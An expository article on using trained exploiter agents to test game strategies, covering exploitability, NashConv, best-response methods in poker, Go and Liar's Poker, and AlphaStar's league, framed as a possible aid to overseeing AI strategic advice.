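# Trained exploiter agents as a substitute for human judgment of strategies

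## Why strategies are hard to judge, and what an exploiter does instead

An exploiter is an AI agent trained only to beat a particular opponent or group of opponents. It need not play well against anyone else. Exploiters come from game-playing AI, and the best-known ones were training opponents for DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. Researchers can also use exploiters to test a strategy without asking anyone whether it looks good. They freeze the strategy, train an exploiter against it, and see how badly the strategy loses.

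Such a test would be most useful where people have little reason to trust their own judgment of a plan. An AI system might advise a company on a negotiation, or a ministry on a military stand-off, and the people it advises may be worse strategists than it is. Whether a trained opponent can replace their judgment depends on several assumptions. Explaining those assumptions requires some terms from game theory and machine learning.

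### Games, strategies and training

Game theory covers any situation in which one party's outcome depends on what the others do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists wage bargaining, market transactions and arms races as examples, along with chess. A strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does in every possible situation. Offering 4,000 for a car is a single move. A strategy for buying the car also covers what the buyer does if the seller refuses, asks for 4,800, or mentions another interested buyer. Machine-learning researchers call a strategy a "policy". A payoff is the number that scores an outcome for one party, such as the difference between the most the buyer would have paid and what she actually paid.

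In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Haggling over price alone comes close, since the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. In the encyclopedia's example, two hunters can catch a deer only together, and a shared deer is worth 2 to each of them. Either can instead catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, but a partner who keeps hunting the deer then gets nothing.

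A counter-strategy is a strategy chosen to do well against a particular opposing strategy, and the best response is the counter-strategy with the highest expected payoff. Paper is the best response to a child who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Drivers who all keep to the right are in equilibrium, because no driver does better by switching sides alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick at random with equal odds, because an opponent could exploit any more predictable play.

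Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock. A game like that has no single ranking of strategies from worst to best, and a strategy that beats the champion may lose to one the champion would beat easily.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Self-play is a variant in which the agent's opponent is a copy of itself. It has produced superhuman players of Go and chess, but the agent can cycle through the same strategies, a well-known weakness that DeepMind illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its latest self each time without making overall progress.

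### What a reader of a plan cannot see

Somebody who reads a strategy can check whether the budget adds up, whether each step is legal, and whether the plan contradicts itself. These checks don't show how the plan will fare against an opponent, because that depends on replies the opponent has not yet made and has every reason to hide. The reader has to imagine those replies. Thomas Schelling, the economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, described this difficulty as an impossibility theorem in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length. He argued that however rigorous the analysis, nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". For Schelling this was the one reason in principle to play a game out, since the other players may think of things the analyst would not.

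There is some evidence that people are poor at supplying the missing replies. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a confrontation between nations preparing for war. They used obscure conflicts or disguised them, and asked participants to choose from three to six options the decision that the parties had reached. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Novices were right 29% of the time and experts 32%, although people surveyed by Green and Armstrong had expected experts to reach 45%. More experience did not help, as specialists with under five years in conflict management were right 36% of the time and those with more were right 29% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between conflicts.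 Experts got 73% right on the nurses' dispute and none right on the takeover bid, though only eight of them tried that one.

Green and Armstrong's explanation is that parties to a conflict act and react many times, changing as they do, while people who reason through a sequence of stages tend to treat their best guess about an early stage as certain. Because errors compound, a reader who has an independent 70% chance of predicting each of four successive replies correctly will get the whole sequence right about 24% of the time. She will probably feel much more confident than that.

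Thinking harder about the other side barely helps. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) had participants imagine themselves in the other parties' positions across nine conflicts. Naval postgraduate students, who counted as the experts, were right 31% of the time and novices 33%, against 28% for guessing. When groups of novices took the roles and dealt with one another, a method called simulated interaction, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reported similar accuracy, with 31% for 23 game theorists, 32% for students using unaided judgment, and 62% for simulated interaction.

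These results are only indirect evidence about exploiters. The participants forecast what adversaries did, not whether a plan was good. The role-players tried to behave as the real parties would, whereas an exploiter looks for the most damaging reply, even if a real opponent is unlikely to find it. Green also ran all three experiments, so similar experiments by other researchers would be useful. Still, the gap between 31% and 60% is large, and it suggests that interaction produces information that readers fail to work out in their heads.

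### Proofs, programs and counters

A mathematical proof has no hidden part of this kind. No opponent will respond to it, so a competent reader can check it by checking every line. Similarly, one can check a sorting program by running it on test lists and looking at the output. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, and proposes a law that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

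Strategies have an asymmetry too, but it favours the critic. Write $v(s,c)$ for the expected payoff of strategy $s$ against counter-strategy $c$. To claim that $s$ is good for at least some level $t$, whatever the opponent does, is to claim that

$$v(s,c) \geq t \quad \text{for every } c.$$

One counter-strategy that pushes the payoff below $t$ refutes the claim, and people can confirm the refutation by playing the game enough times, even if they could not have found the counter-strategy themselves. Nothing equally short confirms the claim, because "every $c$" includes replies that nobody checking it would think of. The contrast with programs is limited because software security has the same asymmetry. Engineers can usually confirm a vulnerability once somebody points it out, but no single example can show them that a program has none.

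*AI safety via debate* (2018) draws a related line with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Questions whose answers come with a short, quickly checkable piece of evidence form the class NP. Perfect play in a competitive game of limited length, such as Go with a cap on the number of turns, falls in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and almost certainly goes well beyond it. The paper shows that a judge with only modest computing power can nevertheless get the right answer to a PSPACE question by watching two optimal opponents argue it out. Its everyday version is an amateur Go player who watches two professionals play one game and can estimate which of them is better. The amateur could not have evaluated either professional's plan in advance. She only has to follow the rules and see who wins. (The paper offers all this as an analogy, and does not expect practical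 training methods to reach everything in PSPACE.)

### Evaluation and improvement

The exploiter takes over the search for a counter-strategy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that makes this practical. Once one agent's policy stops changing, the other agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The frozen opponent is part of the environment, as dice would be. It may behave randomly, but it does not learn, so the exploiter can use standard reinforcement learning to find out what works against it. In self-play, both agents keep learning, so neither trains against a fixed opponent.

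An exploiter can do two jobs. One is evaluation, where the result of interest is the weakness that the exploiter finds. A recent example concerns Solly, an AI player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid in turn. For *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), the researchers froze versions of Solly from different points in its training and trained separate exploiters against them, one for each position at the table. In the three-player game a single exploiter learned while two frozen copies of Solly filled the other seats. Against a version with only 10,000 steps of training behind it, the exploiters won an average reward of about 1.0, a clear sign that this early Solly had holes. The researchers treat such winnings as a lower bound, because a better exploiter might find more. (How to turn winnings of this kind into a measure, exploitability, is a matter of its own.)

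The exploiter's other job is to improve the main agent by serving as an opponent in training. *AlphaStar*'s exploiters did this, and DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat everybody else. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) shows the mechanism on a small scale, in two-player Atari games. During training, the main agent plays the equilibrium strategy implied by its current estimates, and the exploiter plays the best response to it. This leads the main agent into the parts of the game it still plays badly, where it most needs practice.

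Training a strategy and evaluating it are easy to confuse, because anything that reliably finds weaknesses can also generate training data. Wei makes this point more generally when he equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a reinforcement-learning environment. But an opponent can be excellent for training and still be a poor test, for example because the strategy has already adapted to that opponent's habits. The main concern from here on is evaluation, since that is the job that could replace human judgment.

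### The argument for substitution

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Similarly, a patient who cannot read a scan might ask a second radiologist to look for mistakes in the first one's report. Researchers have proposed many such methods, including debate between AI systems and breaking a hard question into parts that people can check, but none has clearly solved the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that better-trained judges and better interfaces are likely to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited. It also finds it unclear whether the more sophisticated proposals work on research tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of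 a frontier laboratory using these protocols in production.

An exploiter looks like an attractive substitute for human judgment of strategic advice, because the person in charge only has to be able to read a score. She does not have to understand the plan or why it is good. We need five premises to conclude that if a serious attempt to train an exploiter against a strategy fails, people have good reason to rely on that strategy without having judged it sound themselves.

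1. A strategy's worth lies in its results against opponents who respond to it. Otherwise the exploiter measures the wrong thing. The design of a flood wall is good or bad because of what the river does, and the river does not study the wall for weak points.

2. The exploiter is strong enough for its failure to be informative. A beginner who cannot find an answer to a chess opening has shown nothing about the opening. (If the beginner does find one, her weakness no longer matters, so only failed searches need this premise.)

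3. The opponents tried represent those that matter. Every training run explores some styles of play and neglects others, and a clean record against the wrong adversaries is no comfort when the right one turns up.

4. The simulator allows the moves that the world allows. The simulator is the program or rule set in which strategies are played out and scored, and an exploiter can find only the replies that exist there. If a simulated wage negotiation has no option to leak an offer to the press, no amount of training will reveal that the employer's plan collapses once somebody leaks it.

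5. People can score the outcomes without bringing back the judgment that they meant to replace. In Go they count the points. If a panel of experts has to decide which government came out of a simulated crisis better off, the method still rests on expert judgment, and has only moved it from the plan to the result.

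## Exploitability: the score a strategy gets against its best opponent

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 20%, so she averages 0.3 a round. Always playing rock would average −0.1, and always playing scissors −0.2. Mixing moves can't average more than 0.3, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of these three. Always playing paper is therefore a best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.3.

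Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, beyond the value of the game. The value is the payoff a player gets when both sides play an equilibrium. (In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same payoff, so the value is a single number.) Let $v(s,c)$ again stand for the expected payoff of strategy $s$ against counter-strategy $c$, and $v^*$ for the value of the game to the player who uses $s$. Then

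$$e(s) = v^* - \min_c v(s,c).$$

The minimum is the score $s$ gets against the counter-strategy that hurts it most. In rock-paper-scissors both players have the same options, so $v^*$ is 0. The minimum for the player above is −0.3.

### Adding up both seats

Many games treat the two players differently. In two-player poker they put in different stakes before the first bet, so an agent needs a strategy for each seat, and researchers score the pair $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced a standard software library for this research, gives the usual formulas. If $u_i(\pi)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, her incentive to deviate is what she would gain by switching to a best response while the other player stays put:

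$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's strategy. NashConv is the sum of these incentives, and the exploitability of the pair is the average:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1(\pi) + \delta_2(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{2}.$$

In a zero-sum game $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ cancel, so NashConv is the sum of a best responder's winnings in each seat. Researchers can compute it without knowing the value of the game, because any advantage to one seat is an equal disadvantage to the other and the two cancel in the sum. An agent that played 50/30/20 in both seats of rock-paper-scissors would have a NashConv of 0.6 and an exploitability of 0.3. Some papers report the sum and others the average, so a factor of two between published figures may only reflect this difference in convention.

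Neither incentive can be negative, since a player can always keep her current strategy. NashConv is therefore zero only if both incentives are zero, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

Zero exploitability also guarantees a payoff. In a zero-sum game player 2's best response is whatever leaves player 1 with the least, so

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

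The first term is at least $v^*$, because player 1 could switch to an equilibrium strategy and secure that much. The second is at most $v^*$, because player 2 could switch to an equilibrium strategy and hold player 1 to that much. If the difference is zero, both terms equal $v^*$, and no opponent can push the expected payoff of $\pi_1$ below $v^*$, the value of the game. If NashConv is a small $\epsilon$, the same argument guarantees player 1 at least $v^* - \epsilon$. When NashConv is zero and the agent plays each seat half the time, no opponent can do better than tie on average (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*).

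Low exploitability guarantees only a strategy's worst-case result. Picking rock, paper and scissors with equal odds breaks even on average against everyone, including a child who always plays rock and would lose every time to a player who always plays paper. Rudolph and colleagues observe that agents with low exploitability do tend to win reliably in complex games in practice, but the mathematics above doesn't imply this empirical tendency.

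### The lower bound

An exploiter that tried only rock and scissors against the 50/30/20 player would lose with both. Its best result would be −0.1, and a tester who trusted it would report the strategy safe. The error can only go in this direction. Since $\min_c v(s,c)$ is no larger than the payoff against any particular counter-strategy, every $c$ that anyone finds satisfies

$$v^* - v(s,c) \leq e(s).$$

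An exploiter's winnings above the value of the game are thus a lower bound on exploitability, no matter how it won them. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) expresses exploitability in the full game as exploitability against the strategies found so far, plus a gap that is never negative. In the example, the tester measures −0.1 and the gap is 0.4, so the true exploitability is 0.3. To calculate the gap, the tester would need the exact best response, which she failed to find.

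Every exploiter gives a valid lower bound, so a tester can run several and keep the highest. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games among thousands of agents, trains three best responders with different learning methods for 50,000 practice runs each and reports the strongest result as a lower bound. The bound holds for expected payoffs, but a tester can measure only averages over a finite number of games. The best record among many exploiters is likely to be partly luck, so the tester should replay that exploiter on fresh games before quoting its score.

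### Computing a best response exactly

In a small enough game, software can find the best response by working backwards. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the procedure for a trained neural network. The software first visits every information state, meaning everything a player could have seen and done up to some point, and records how likely the frozen agent is to choose each move there. It then starts from the final positions, where the payoffs are known, and carries values back up the game tree one move at a time. When information is hidden, the best responder has to choose one move for all the situations she can't tell apart, so the software weights each situation by how likely the frozen agent's play makes it.

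Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games with millions of information states, including a version of Liar's Dice. They released it because few such programs were publicly available, and researchers had mostly relied on tiny games or on playing agents against each other.

Exploitability becomes impossible to calculate exactly in games far smaller than the ones people care about. Researchers calculated it exactly in 2011 for heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, which has around $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit form, where players can bet any number of their chips, has around $10^{160}$, and Go has about $10^{170}$. A computer examining a billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$ of them.

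Playing agents against each other is still the standard measure in large games, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but it is a poor guide to the worst case. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but are exploitable themselves.

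### Local best response

The best no-limit poker programs of 2016 seemed nearly equal. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margin in each match between the top three programs was less than 24 of these units, while folding every hand loses 750. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested two of those three programs and two older ones against local best response, an opponent that looks only one move ahead. This opponent calculates each move during play and needs no training.

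At the start of a hand, local best response treats every pair of private cards the tested program might hold as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, local best response looks up how often the program would have taken that action with each possible pair, multiplies each pair's old probability by that frequency, and rescales the results to sum to one. This application of Bayes' rule is exact because the tester has access to the program's strategy.

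On its own turn, local best response estimates what each available bet is worth. It assumes that the program may fold immediately afterwards, and that otherwise nobody bets again. Let $P$ be the pot, $k$ the chips needed to call, $a$ the size of the raise on top of that, $f$ the probability that the program folds, and $w$ the probability of winning if it doesn't. The raise is then worth

$$U(a) = f P + (1-f)\,[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)(k+a)\,].$$

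Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and local best response wins 55% of the time if nobody bets. Checking is then worth 5.5 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold its weakest 40% of hands, and local best response beats the remaining hands 45% of the time, the bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1, so local best response bets. Local best response folds if no option is worth more than zero.

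Since local best response plays legal poker, its average winnings can't exceed those of the true best response. Lisý and Bowling ran it with different menus of bets, and in some runs made it check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds. These were some of its winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Bets allowed | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 | Full-card program |
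|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call), all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized or all in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

With 97.5% confidence, each of the competition programs had an exploitability above 3,180, so each would lose at least four times as much to its worst-case opponent as it would by folding every hand. The programs all grouped similar hands together and played every hand in a group the same way, and this shortcut caused most of the losses. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match, even though local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

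The third row looks odd because a true best responder never does worse when it has more options, since it can ignore the extra ones. Local best response had 56 bet sizes in every round and won only 763 from Slumbot, compared with 3,763 when it had to wait to bet. It is greedy, and bets big early instead of waiting for information that would make a later bet more profitable. Lisý and Bowling show the same flaw against a toy program that always calls. The best reply to that program is to wait until all the cards are out, then go all in when the chance of winning exceeds one half. That wins about 50 big blinds per hand with the competition's 200-big-blind stacks. Local best response won about 34 when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait for the last two rounds.

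The last column of the table is the most instructive for anyone who wants to use exploiters as tests. The program in that column distinguished every hand, but it had been built for a game with only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all in. When local best response used only those sizes, it lost 536 per hand. A full best response under the same restriction wins 90, so the program had a modest weakness that the search missed. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403, because the program had to treat unfamiliar bets as familiar ones and did so badly.

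### Learning the best response

Local best response uses a rule of thumb about poker, that nobody will bet again, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in another game. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network that learns how good a position is for the exploiter. They combined the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play by simulating them many times.

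At each decision, the exploiter works out how likely each hidden situation is given the frozen opponent's behaviour, as local best response does. It draws one of these situations at random and simulates the game from there, with the frozen strategy choosing the opponent's moves. When the simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. After many repetitions, the exploiter tends to choose the move that the search explored most often. The network is then trained on the results of whole games, which improves later searches.

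The exploiter works best when it can query the frozen strategy directly. If the strategy is slow to query, or reveals only its moves and not their probabilities, researchers can train a second network to imitate it and search against that network instead. The resulting exploiter may be weaker, but its winnings against the real strategy are still a valid lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. A stricter requirement is that the software must be able to list every hidden situation the opponent might be in. This is feasible when the opponent holds two cards from a deck, but much harder in games with more hidden information.

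Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games where they knew how much an exact best response would win. Against opponents that moved at random, the exploiter won at least 95% of that amount in most of the games. They also tested it in several small games against stronger opponents, which they made by running an algorithm that gradually approaches equilibrium and stopping it after ten iterations, while some weaknesses remained. Against these opponents, the exploiter recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value. In limit hold'em against random play, the exact NashConv was 8,800 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The learned exploiter found 7,960, and local best response found 5,690.

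*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, uses a similar check before moving to an auction too large for exact calculation. It blends equilibrium play with random play to produce strategies of known exploitability, and finds that a learned best response estimates that exploitability accurately. Such checks are worth having, but they show only that the exploiter finds the kind of flaw the researchers planted, in games small enough to solve. The paper presents its exploitability figure for the large auction as a lower bound.

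The exploiter did less well in no-limit poker. It won 1,259 from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That beats the 522 and 763 that local best response had won from the original without being told to wait, but it is less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response reached with its best settings. So a one-step calculation, hand-tuned by people who knew poker, found far more than a general method that ran on more than a hundred specialised chips. (The comparison is a little loose because the two versions of Slumbot may have differed.)

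In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two agents based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi. The agents differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. The first won only 23% of its games against the second. But the exploiter won about 20% of its games against the first agent and about 40% against the second, so they concluded that the first agent was less exploitable despite its worse head-to-head record.

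An exploiter that wins 40% of its games is losing to its target. If even play means winning half, neither result was evidence of exploitability, and the ranking compared two searches that had both failed to find a winning strategy. Timbers and colleagues then changed the training schedule. AlphaZero's strength depends on how many lines it simulates before each move. They started the exploiter against a version that simulated one line, and raised the number through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 to the full 800. The exploiter now won around 90% of its games, with the same rules and the same target as before. Presumably the easier opponents gave it some early wins to learn from.

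### Exploiters against Solly

The study of Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, used much simpler exploiters called deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each available move. In the evaluation games, they always took the move with the highest estimate. An agent that never randomises would be a very poor general player of a bluffing game, but this doesn't hurt an exploiter, because some fixed reply to a frozen opponent is always at least as good as any random mixture of replies, as paper was in the earlier example.

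Each exploiter was a small network by current standards, with three hidden layers of 64 units, and trained for a million steps. After every 5,000 steps, the researchers evaluated it over 1,000 rounds, and they reported the average of the last ten evaluations. In the three-player game, where winning every round through a successful bid would score 2, the exploiters' average reward was about 0.25 against well-trained versions of Solly, down from 1.0 against the early version. The exploiter's seat made no material difference.

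The score may have fallen because Solly had fewer weaknesses left, or because the remaining ones were too subtle for these exploiters to find. Making the hidden layers four times larger and training on bigger batches did not raise the score, which is some evidence that network size wasn't the obstacle. A longer run or a different learning method might still have found more weaknesses, and Solly itself had trained on billions of hands.

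An exploiter beat even the well-trained Solly. Over 1,000 hands of the two-player game, Solly won 44% of the hands and lost about 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players had won only 4 units per 100 hands from it, over 100 hands and with a standard error of 10, so their result is consistent with having no advantage. Someone who saw only the human results could easily have concluded that Solly had no weaknesses to fix.

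The three-player score of 0.25 is less informative than it would be in a two-player game. *Beyond Reasoning* acknowledges that equilibrium play doesn't give the same worst-case guarantee with three or more players. The score measures how much one opponent can gain against two copies of Solly, but it is of little use for predicting how much one Solly could lose to two opponents working together.

### Replaying a win

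Anyone who doubts an exploiter's win can replay it. Over 100 rounds, always playing paper against the 50/30/20 player should earn about 30 points, with a standard error of about 8, so a few hours of play by hand is enough to rule out luck. The strategy's designers can also use the lost games to see where it went wrong, as Timbers and colleagues recommend.

Replaying a failed search doesn't help in the same way. If the exploiter that tried only rock and scissors played a million rounds, its tester would have a precise estimate of its average loss, 0.1 a round, but still wouldn't know how well the best opponent would do.

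## AlphaStar's league: exploiters as testers and as training partners

Unlike the exploiters that researchers built for poker, Go and Liar's Poker, AlphaStar's exploiters attacked agents that were still learning, so those agents could practice on each weakness the exploiters found. DeepMind also treated the exploiters' results as a test. Some exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which DeepMind took as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit.

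In StarCraft II, two players collect resources, construct buildings and train armies. A player wins when the opponent gives up or loses all their buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different buildings and units. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. A game takes about ten minutes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, and an agent makes thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won.

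### Why self-play fell short

Self-play in StarCraft II can cycle through strategies as it does in rock-paper-scissors, with units such as Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals in place of the three moves. An agent that stops using Stalkers no longer gets practice at beating them, so it may start losing to an earlier version of itself that it used to beat.

Fictitious self-play is the standard remedy. The agent trains against all its earlier versions, each with equal probability, and looks for a best response to that mixture. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium if the agent finds a best response every time.

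DeepMind found that even training against all earlier versions with equal odds didn't produce strong agents in StarCraft II. This method wastes many games. An agent might already beat 450 of 500 earlier versions almost every time, and it learns little from beating them again. If one of the 500 has a devastating attack, the agent meets it in only 0.2% of games, and can lose all of those games while keeping an excellent average.

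A worse problem is that some strategies never enter the mixture. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, its results get worse at first because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Winning with aircraft takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random experiments are very unlikely to produce. The agent therefore goes back to ground units before it has learned to use aircraft well. No rule for choosing among past opponents can fix this if none of them learned to use aircraft.

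### Choosing harder opponents

AlphaStar's answer to the first problem was prioritised fictitious self-play. The agent still trains against frozen earlier players, but it meets some more often than others. Let $x_b$ be the agent's current probability of beating player $b$. It meets $b$ with probability

$$\frac{f(x_b)}{\sum_c f(x_c)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents and $f$ is one of two weightings:

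$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad \text{or} \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The first weighting favours opponents that usually beat the agent, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The second favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. Suppose there are only three opponents, and the agent beats them 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. It would divide its games among them like this:

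| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal odds | $1-x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 3% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 34% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 33% | 62% | 76% | 23% |

Vinyals and colleagues use the first weighting by default. Even if a devastating counter-strategy is too rare to lower the agent's average win rate much, the agent faces it repeatedly until it learns an answer. This pushes the agent to improve its worst-case performance, which is what exploitability measures, at least among the opponents in the pool. The second weighting helps an agent that is losing nearly all its games against the strongest players. Such an agent would learn little from more of these losses, just as the Go exploiter in the previous section made little progress until it could start against an easier version of its target.

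Some self-play is still useful. Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods in a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and $10^{10}$ steps of training, where a step is one observation and the action that follows. They rated the agents with Elo, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. Self-play alone reached 1519, fictitious self-play with equal odds reached 1143, and the prioritised version reached 1273. An even mixture of self-play and prioritised play reached 1540.

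Plain self-play scores almost as high on Elo as the mixture, but it forgets more. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by each agent's win rate against its most difficult past version. This averaged 46% over training for self-play, compared with about 70% for the other three methods.

### Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters

AlphaStar's league was a growing collection of agents, some still learning and some frozen. All started as copies of a network trained to imitate human players. The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

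| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% prioritised play against all past players; 15% prioritised play against past main exploiters and earlier main agents they can no longer beat | Main agents | Prioritised play against all past players |
| A frozen copy joins the league | Every $2 \times 10^9$ steps | On beating the main agents in over 70% of games, or after $4 \times 10^9$ steps | On beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after $2 \times 10^9$ steps |
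| Return to the imitation network | Never | After each copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who later tried to build a similar league with less computing power in *TStarBot-X*, estimate that AlphaStar took about a day to run $4 \times 10^9$ steps. A main exploiter therefore had roughly a day to find a weakness before starting over. League exploiters started over about every two days on average.

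The resets are meant to add variety. An exploiter that has found one successful attack would otherwise keep refining it, and starting over gives it a chance to find another. The attack doesn't have to be sound play in general. No main exploiter trains against the league exploiters, so a league exploiter can use a reckless strategy that would fail against an opponent who expected it. Once a copy of that exploiter joins the league, the main agents have to learn to deal with it.

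In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind, showed the interviewer a match in which AlphaStar built a defensive wall with a gap and then plugged the gap with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind attributed this to reinforcement learning in general and the exploiters especially, since an exploiter would probably have sneaked through any hole.

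The full league had twelve learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each agent trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, and by the end the league contained almost 900 players.

### What the exploiters added

To find out whether the exploiters earned their keep, Vinyals and colleagues trained leagues with and without them in the simplified setup:

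| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 284 points would mean winning about 84% of games against an agent from the league without exploiters. This is only a rough guide in a game with cycles, where an agent's record depends on whom it plays. Relative population performance compares two leagues when each uses its best mixture of players.

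The last column covers every agent in the league, including the exploiters, so some of the rise may come from the exploiters' own strength, which wouldn't help someone who planned to use only the main agent. The Elo column is better evidence for that purpose because it rates only the main agents, against a separate set of test opponents.

The comparison also covers only the early part of training. By Han and colleagues' estimate of the training speed, $10^{10}$ steps take about two and a half days, while the full run lasted 44 days. Exploiters that start from the imitation network have a better chance against a main agent that has trained for only a couple of days.

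### The exploiters' results as evidence

After the full run, Vinyals and colleagues held a tournament among all the players the league had produced. The main agents had improved steadily, while the main exploiters had done worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust.

The decline in the main exploiters' results is probably a sign that the main agents had closed their weaknesses, but the resets make it hard to say how strong a sign. Late in training, each main exploiter had about a day to prepare against opponents that had been learning for weeks. Its results would also have declined if the main agents still had weaknesses but had become too good for a day-old opponent to reach the positions where those weaknesses showed. Han and colleagues observe that the league exploiters kept improving despite their resets, so starting over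 didn't rule out progress. But they also observe that the main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents as training proceeded, and argue that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere.

In a second tournament, the main agents played validation agents from outside the league, which DeepMind had trained to follow particular human strategies. The main agents never met these opponents in training. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents did better against them as training went on. (The caption to the relevant graph in DeepMind's manuscript describes a rising share of validation agents that beat the main agents, which would mean the opposite, but it also calls the trend evidence of robustness, so the wording is probably a slip.) These results don't depend on how long the exploiters had to train. But the validation agents followed human strategies, and the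 main agents had learned from human games too, so the tournament provides little evidence about strategies that human players rarely use.

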